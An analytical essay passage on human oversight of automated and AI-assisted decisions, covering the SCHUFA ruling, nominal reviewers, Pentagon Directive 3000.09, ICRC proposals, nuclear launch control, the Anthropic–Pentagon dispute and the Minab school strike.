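Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human contribution took a decision outside the article, a lender could avoid the rule by paying someone to press a button. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the companies made the decisions.

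The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. The Court of Justice also noted that, under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation because it did not make the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

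The judgment makes the line between advice and decision depend on how the advice is used, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. This seems right in principle, since an applicant gains nothing from a loan officer's presence if the score settles the matter. But it is awkward for the agency, whose compliance with the law depends on how its customers behave.

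The court did not set a percentage at which a lender draws strongly on a score. Counting how often officers follow the score would not show whether they defer to it or would have made the same decision without it. To find out, the lender could hide the score in a random half of low-scoring cases until the officer has made a provisional decision. If officers refused 95 in 100 applications with the score and 60 in 100 without it, the score would be changing about a third of the outcomes. If the figures were 95 and 93, it would be changing very few.

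### Showing that a reviewer is more than nominal

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 in 2018, under which "a token gesture" does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. SB 1120 is more specific because it names the reviewer's profession and the records to consider. The British test of profiling concerns how much the machine contributed to the decision, so it is closer to *SCHUFA*.

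In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the European standard to Uber, which had removed several drivers from its platform after software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Making the organisation prove that its reviewers do real work is sensible, because a driver has no way to find out how Uber reviewed the case.

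The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest evidence to collect. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine care. If the figures are right, a licensed doctor signed each refusal but had no time to read the patient's records, which SB 1120 now requires reviewers to do. A long review proves much less, since a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file and still just follow the system's recommendation.

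The share of outputs that a reviewer overrides is harder to interpret. A rate of zero could mean that the reviewer approves everything without checking or that the system made no mistakes that month. Requiring a minimum rate would do more harm than good, because a clerk could meet it by rejecting one case in twenty at random. An organisation learns more by planting cases with known answers among real ones, as the hospital could with its scans.

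Showing that a reviewer is independent can also conflict with getting decisions right. A loan officer who mostly ignores an accurate score is clearly involved in the decision, but will probably make more mistakes than one who follows it. Under the *SCHUFA* test, heavy reliance is a reason to protect the applicant, whether or not the reliance was wise. That makes more sense as a way to ensure that somebody can explain the decision and answer for it than as a way to reduce errors.

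### Do the criteria fit the reasons?

Legislators and scholars usually give both aims. Corrêa (2025), in *Better together*, examines the link between oversight and fairness in the AI Act, and finds claims in the literature that oversight reduces bias and error and that it makes people accountable. But the laws do not use either aim to decide when a person is needed:

| Rule | When it applies | What a person does |
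|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk use or product | Oversees, and can override or stop the system |
| Canada's directive | Severe effects that are hard to reverse | Makes the final decision |
| California's SB 1120 | Refusal, delay or change of care on medical grounds | Decides after considering the patient's records |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect | Reviews on request, where automation is allowed |
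| UK Act of 2025 | Legal or similarly significant effect | Reviews on request |

Concern about errors only partly explains why the requirement for a human decision depends on severity. Mistakes in grave decisions are more harmful, but the gravity of a decision doesn't make a reviewer better at finding them. Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision with any level IV system, whether the system errs once in ten cases or once in 10,000. With the more accurate system, the official could easily add more errors than they remove. If accuracy were the only reason for the rule, the government should drop it for any system that tests show to be more accurate without the official.

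A practical defence of the rule is that a department can judge how serious a decision is before it buys any software, whereas measuring error rates takes thousands of cases with known answers. Severity is also harder for a supplier to manipulate than a test result. These are good reasons to start with severity, but they do not justify ignoring evidence about error rates once the department has it.

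Requiring a person to make decisions that have legal effect makes more sense for accountability than for catching errors. People whose benefits the state ends can expect someone to answer for the decision, however accurate the system is. But legal effect is a poor guide to where errors are likely. A system that recommends films may be wrong far more often than one that assesses benefit claims, yet no one needs an official to review its recommendations.

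Reversibility is most useful for deciding whether a person must act before a decision takes effect or can review it afterwards. But whether a decision can be undone often depends on how quickly the review comes. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to respond to a request for human intervention, and it can take two more if the case is complex. If a benefits office wrongly stops a claimant's payments, it can repay her later, but if she cannot pay the rent for three months, she may lose her home before the money arrives.

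## Human judgement over the use of force

Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so any human judgement has to come before it. Governments disagree about how specific that judgement must be. An officer could approve every target, or could choose an area, a period and a type of target and let the weapon find targets that match.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define this phrase, but its other definitions show that it can't mean that a person must approve each strike.

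The Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that a person "on the loop" can stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive allows all of these, subject to review, so it does not require a person to approve every strike.

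Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a strip of sea for two hours and attack any warship of a certain class. Nobody approves the particular ship it attacks, but the commander has judged that ships of this class are lawful targets, that no civilian vessel in the area looks like one, and that neither fact will change within two hours. The directive requires the drone to finish within the time and area the commander intended, or to break off or ask an operator for more input. If the commander had picked out one flotilla, the same drone would have counted as semi-autonomous.

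Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and that testers have planned for an enemy who adapts. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles don't need this review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases, but the basic requirement of human judgement still applies.

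The requirement for an "appropriate" level of human judgement is intentionally vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats said that the right level depends on the setting. This is reasonable because a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a town need different rules. But it makes the standard hard to enforce, since an officer accused of using too little judgement can reply that the level was appropriate.

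Even the clearer definitions leave gaps. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to destroy a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to it. If the drones hit a farmer's tractor, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible.

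Officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official claimed in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 article from the American news site NOTUS, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this. The claim may describe current practice better than the rule, since Just Security said in July that it knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack. Some drones that could choose and strike a target by themselves reportedly wait for an operator's consent because their users prefer it, so a commander could drop that requirement without modifying the drone.

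### The overdue revision and the Senate's bill

President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and its directives website still has the January 2023 text. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a December memo sets deadlines for a new command, two months after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

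Congress has tried to put the standard into law, which a president could not rewrite by memorandum. The Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its June draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that people would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

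These requirements are more useful than the phrase they elaborate, because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop control or keeps a record. The draft also requires "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly had sought this wording. The draft does not ban autonomous weapons. Liang notes that it largely endorses them and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

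Small differences in wording determine which weapons such rules cover. One bill in the U.S. Congress keeps the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can "select and engage" targets by itself. Another covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Under the second wording, a missile that an operator aims at one tank could count as autonomous if it recognises the tank without help.

The House Armed Services Committee preferred a shorter provision that directs the Pentagon to update its policy and lets it decide more of the content. But the House plan covers more than weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover software that only proposes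 targets.

The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had to pass both chambers then. The Senate committee's June rules were therefore not yet law, and they are a guide to what the committee wanted rather than to what Congress will enact. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of an earlier law, the 2026 defence act.

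### Calls for human control

Critics of the American standard usually ask for meaningful human control, but most don't ask for a person to approve each strike either. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It recommended restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, and requiring that people can supervise them and step in. An air-defence gun could meet these rules without a person approving each strike.

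The two approaches give different answers for three invented weapons:

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a crew supervises | Allowed without senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Drone that hunts tanks in a set area, out of contact | Allowed if senior officials approve | Probably not allowed, since nobody can step in |
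| Drone that picks out people to attack | Allowed if senior officials approve | Banned |

The directive regulates how the armed forces develop and use a weapon, while the ICRC would also limit what the weapon may attack. The ICRC would ban its use against people partly to protect their dignity, so better target recognition would not lift the ban. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants new international law to ensure human control over force (*RevCon Press release Sat 21st*).

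Governments have discussed such a law in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate binding rules, the legal news site Jurist reports. It gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether the instrument is binding only after the draft is finished.

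Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Because decisions required consensus, either country could have blocked a mandate even if every other member wanted it.

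The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate commits states to drafting a text, but the same countries can block it again in 2028. The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere without them, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. It would not bind the countries that stayed out, though it might make their weapons harder to sell or defend in public.

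### Speed, lost contact and stress

Missile defence offers the clearest case for acting without individual approval. Suppose ten missiles appear 30 kilometres from a ship, all travelling at 600 metres a second, so they will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer must approve each interception and takes eight seconds each time, the officer can approve only six before the missiles arrive. The other four will hit the ship, even if interceptors reach their targets instantly.

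This argument is sound for defensive systems, but its supporters sometimes apply it too broadly. The defender can't choose when an attack comes, the targets are objects, and the crew can decide in advance when to switch the system on and where in the sky it may fire. An attacker usually chooses when to strike, so a commander with a week to plan a raid can't claim there was no time to check the target, although a target that appears for two minutes during the raid is a harder case.

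Automated defence systems also make mistakes that their supervisors fail to stop. In 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the plane as an enemy missile. The battery's operators had about a minute to question the classification. A rule against firing where friendly planes were returning to base might have protected the Tornado, but nominal supervision would not have.

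If a drone needs its operator's approval to fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the radio link. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without a link. It also describes a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which operators selected the final targets but the drones could adjust their flight and complete an attack if the signal failed.

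The Ukrainian arrangement shows that an approved strike can sometimes go ahead despite jamming. An operator can approve a strike on a parked bomber before the link fails, and the bomber will probably still be there 30 seconds later. The approval becomes less reliable as the scene changes. A drone that has been out of contact for an hour and is looking for any vehicle on a road is relying on a judgement that nobody has been able to revise. Its designers can make it return home by default, in which case the army loses some strikes to jamming, or make it carry on, in which case a bad judgement could harm whoever is on the road.

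States also face competitive pressure to accept the second drawback. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are introducing, but Senator Ruben Gallego feared that taking people out of the process makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Both could be right, and a state that worries only about falling behind will tend to overlook Gallego's point until its rivals have overlooked it too.

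Supporters of autonomy add that people make terrible decisions under fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship as if to attack, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing. A Navy inquiry later attributed the misreading largely to stress. A machine that relied on the altitude data would not have made that particular mistake.

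That is a good reason to give the crew software that alerts them to evidence against their judgement, such as a loud warning that the aircraft is climbing. It is a weaker reason to let the software fire, because the software might misidentify the aircraft for some other reason. Nobody knows how often that would happen in war, because test ranges don't reproduce an enemy who is trying to fool the sensors. The same trick could also work on thousands of identical weapons. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate committee wanted the same office to check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

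### Nuclear weapons and the Petrov case

Despite their countries' rivalry, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement was not legally binding, set up no inspections, and did not cover the warning systems and planning software that inform the decision. The Senate committee's draft has a similar limit. It would forbid the use of AI in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

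People often defend human control with the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at a warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

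Petrov's case is a real example of Meehl's broken leg, because he knew things that the satellite software did not take into account. It also shows the value of a gate. Soviet procedure required people to pass the warning on and act on it, so doubt led to delay rather than a launch.

The incident doesn't prove that Petrov alone prevented a war, because his superiors would also have had to believe the alarm, and they would have seen that radar had detected nothing. It also doesn't show that officers usually judge well. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet pilot acting on orders had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Petrov later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

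Simple arithmetic also supported his answer. Suppose that on any day the chance of a real attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand. Over a million days there would be about one attack and a thousand false alarms, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A machine that dismissed every alarm would have been right in 1983, and so would one programmed to treat five missiles as too few for a real attack.

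The better argument for human control over nuclear launches holds even if people judge no more accurately than machines. A mistaken launch could kill millions and could not be undone, while a country with submarines at sea would lose little of its power to retaliate by waiting a few more minutes. This is a reason to have several independent obstacles to a launch, including a person who can refuse. That person is a weaker obstacle if they see only what an AI system has selected and summarised, and the Lima statement does nothing to prevent this.

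### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the dispute over autonomous weapons came to centre on a contract. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang recounts that Anthropic, whose Claude models the armed forces already used, refused to drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

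Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable to run them. Amodei argued in February that such weapons might one day prove important for national defence, but that using current models in them would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. It did not object to Claude helping people plan attacks. NOTUS mentions reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war on Iran, which began on 28 February.

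Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use AI for either purpose. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. In their view, the law and the chain of command set the limits, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask whether a supplier approves.

The Pentagon's position has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But "lawful" is a loose limit here, because no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons and the main restriction on them is a directive that the president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite. Anthropic was also well placed to know how its models fail, so its warning against a use is evidence about their reliability, whether or not it has the right to forbid that use.

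If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought from another company. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might do harm. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. These interim rulings left Anthropic free to work with other agencies but excluded it from Pentagon contracts. Neither court was asked to decide whether an AI model should select targets.

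Both sides said they did not want Claude to run fully autonomous weapons at that point, but they disagreed about who could hold the Pentagon to that limit. A contract is a poor way to do so because it covers only one supplier, which the Pentagon can replace. A law like the one the Senate committee proposed would apply to every supplier's models.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 160 people, many of them pupils. NOTUS describes the strike as an American mistake and reports that outdated data had labelled the school a military facility.

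Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from anonymous sources. In March, people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told *The New York Times* that the inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Publicly available satellite images show that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016.

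The role of AI is less certain. American forces used Claude and other software to handle target information in this war, which is why members of Congress asked whether AI had chosen the school. Anonymous officials told reporters that the mistake was human, which is plausible because an out-of-date database entry can mislead people without AI. But AI could still have played a smaller role, since software that ranks or assembles targets quickly may pass on an old label and leave people less time to question it. Only the records of how this target went from the database to the missile could show whether that happened.

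A person could have caught the error at several points, with very different chances of success:

| Step | What the person could see | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target database | Ten years of images showing a fence and a school | Good, if anyone rechecked old entries |
| Proposing the target | The old label and, on request, recent images | Good, if the analyst asked for them |
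| Approving the strike | A list of targets marked as military | Poor |
| Launching the missile | Coordinates | Almost none |

The officer who approves the strike is the human in the loop, but by then the false label looks like an established fact. Requiring a second officer to approve the same list would have helped little compared with requiring someone to look at a recent image of every building before it goes on the list.

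Lack of time is a weak excuse for not comparing each building with its entry in the database. If an analyst needs 15 minutes per building, 1,000 buildings take 250 hours, or about one week's work for six people. Buildings don't move, so the analysts could do this before a war begins and recheck only the buildings that have changed. AI could help by comparing new images with old ones and flagging changes, such as a new playground at a base.

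The strike would probably have met the standard in Directive 3000.09, because people selected the target and the missile went where they sent it. A treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets would not have prevented it either. The House's proposed guidelines on AI that influences targeting come closer to addressing the problem, but only if they also cover the data that both the software and the officers rely on.

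### When a false report passes from desk to desk

Text can mislead a chain of command just as a target list can, and language models make such text easy to produce. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise shipping records, and the summary wrongly states that a foreign cargo ship is carrying missile parts. The analyst puts this in a report, a duty officer forwards it, a commander proposes boarding the ship, and an admiral agrees. All four have considered the matter, and any of them could have stopped it from going further.

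But only the analyst had the shipping records open. The duty officer could see that the report was clear and came from the right office. The commander could judge whether boarding was lawful and safe if the ship carried missile parts, and the admiral could judge whether the risk of a clash with another navy was worth taking. These are real judgements, but all of them could be sound even if the ship was carrying tractor parts. The admiral might even have been more confident than the analyst, because three people had already passed the report without objecting.

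Adding a fifth approval would make this worse if it only added another signature. It would help more if the report marked which sentences a model had written and linked each one to the record it was based on. The commander's staff could then open the record for the one claim the boarding depends on, which takes a few minutes. They could also ask for evidence from another source, such as a photograph of the ship being loaded.

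A boarding party takes hours to reach a ship, which leaves time for human judgement. A missile crew with 50 seconds doesn't have that time and has to rely on the judgement of whoever decided where and when to switch the system on.
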